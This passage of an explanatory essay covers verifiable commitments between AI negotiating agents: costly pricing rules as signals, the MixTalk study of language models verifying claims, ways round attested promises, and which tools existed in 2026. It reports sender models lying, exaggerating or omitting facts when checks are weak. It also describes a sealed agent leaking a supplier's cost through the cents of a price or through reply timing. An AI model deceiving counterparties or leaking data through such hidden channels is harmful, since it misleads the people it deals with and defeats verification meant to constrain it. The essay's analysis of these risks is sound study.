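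Within these limits, a buyer can use proof to distinguish a seller that wants a long relationship from one that wants a quick profit. Either seller can announce a fair pricing rule, so an announcement alone doesn't show which kind of seller made it. A verifiable rule costs money to set up and prevents some profitable sales. Suppose proving restraint is worth 30 to the first seller, which expects many more orders, and 10 to the second. If the rule costs 20, only the first seller adopts it, and the buyer can tell them apart. At a cost of 5 both would adopt it, and at 40 neither would. When both adopt it, the buyer learns nothing about their plans but is still protected by the rule.

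Xie also gives a numerical example in which proof makes both sides less rigid. Without proof, the seller prices freely and the buyer protects itself by refusing many offers. Proof leads the seller to restrain its prices and the buyer to accept more offers. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the evidence, and the buyer's from 0.24 to 0.56. Xie chose the values to show that such a case can exist, so the example is not evidence of how common it is.

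Some evidence could hurt the buyer. If the seller's agent proves that its data point to a high value, the buyer may accept a higher price, even though the trade would have happened without the proof. The seller may therefore spend more on verification than is good for the two sides combined.

### Deciding what to check

Checking takes time and money, so the supplier has to decide which of the buyer's claims to verify. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how well language models make such choices. In its game, MixTalk, a sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The receiver can check only some of the claims, pays for each check and then estimates all the facts. The smaller games had twelve facts, six of them checkable, and allowed the receiver at most two to four checks, depending on the version. The game penalized senders heavily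 if a check exposed a lie.

Five models played both roles against one another. The table shows their scores as receivers in the smaller games. A receiver's score is roughly its accuracy minus a penalty for the checks it made.

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
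| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The models were about equally accurate, and the large differences in score came from how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent more on checks than it gained from accurate answers. The best senders tended to be weak receivers. Kimi was among the most persuasive senders but the second-worst receiver, and Gemini showed the reverse pattern.

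Mahmud and colleagues then changed how much the receiver could verify, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. The sender lied and exaggerated much more when the receiver could verify nothing. When the receiver could see the truth about everything the sender mentioned, the sender stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver judged best in this version and worst when it could verify nothing.

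The researchers also improved Grok's results by telling it how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and roughly how much they had spent. In the larger games, Grok's spending on checks fell by 19% and its score rose by 6%.

MixTalk concerns claims about facts rather than promises, but the supplier faces a similar choice about what to verify. Confirming that $100,000 is in escrow is cheap and could change whether it ships the gearboxes. Paying for a proof of every message in the negotiation would be far more expensive and give the supplier much less protection.

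### Ways round a verified promise

An attestation covers only one program, so the bicycle maker could honour its promise inside the sealed negotiation and break it through a second agent outside. The sealed agent might even leak the supplier's cost of $70 to the second agent by offering $92.70, with the cents standing for the cost. Allowing only whole-dollar prices would close this channel, though there may be others, such as how long the agent waits before replying. A confidentiality contract would bind the whole company, whichever employee or program broke it, and a court could order the company to hand over its records. But the supplier would first have to suspect misuse, then show that the bicycle maker had not worked out the costs for itself.

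A buyer can formally keep a promise and then undo it by renegotiating. Suppose the escrow pays the supplier $100,000 on delivery, and the next day the bicycle maker says it will order nothing more unless the supplier refunds $10,000. The smart contract cannot prevent this, because the refund is paid outside it. A court might refuse to enforce a change obtained through improper pressure, but threatening to stop buying is usually lawful. When circumstances change, for example because a war makes delivery impossible, a court may excuse the supplier, while a smart contract follows its original rule unless it includes an exception.

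Any update to a model changes the program's fingerprint, even if it only repairs a security fault. If the supplier insists on the old fingerprint, the bicycle maker has to keep using faulty software. If the supplier accepts any version the developer has signed, the promise depends on what the developer does next. This weakens promises about future conduct but not promises to forget, since no later version can recover figures the program has already erased. Human contracts avoid the problem by binding the company rather than its staff. A firm's obligations to its suppliers continue when it replaces its purchasing manager, and they would normally continue when it replaces a model.

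False inputs are harder to deal with. If the bicycle maker's scanner failed to record the delivery, or the supplier falsely claimed that its costs were $80, an attestation would still show that the agreed program had run. The companies could take delivery reports from three sources and accept the result that at least two of them report. If each source is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. This protection disappears if one company controls two of the sources. A court is slower, but it can question witnesses, inspect the gearboxes and punish people for lying. It can also consider facts that nobody had thought to record as data.

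### What is already in use?

Some of these tools are ordinary commercial products, while others exist only in research papers.

| Tool | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation | Available on processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of language-model outputs | Research prototypes |
| Escrow and smart contracts | In everyday use for money and digital assets |
| Signed payment mandates | Google has published a specification, but common standards for agent identity are incomplete |
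| Negotiations that end in provable forgetting | Early prototypes |
| Verifiable restraint in pricing | An economic model |

Prototypes of sealed negotiation have had mixed results. Bottazzi and Park built a version of the board game Diplomacy in which language models could negotiate under these rules. They expected more alliances, but the models exchanged fewer messages, and their alliances were fewer and weaker. Testing a real system is also awkward because researchers, like other outsiders, can't see the messages.

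The supplier can therefore protect its $100,000 now, with an escrow account and a signed mandate from a company it could sue. It has no equally reliable way to protect its cost figures. It could sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept the risk, or tell the buyer's agent only which parts of the gearbox are expensive and withhold the exact numbers.
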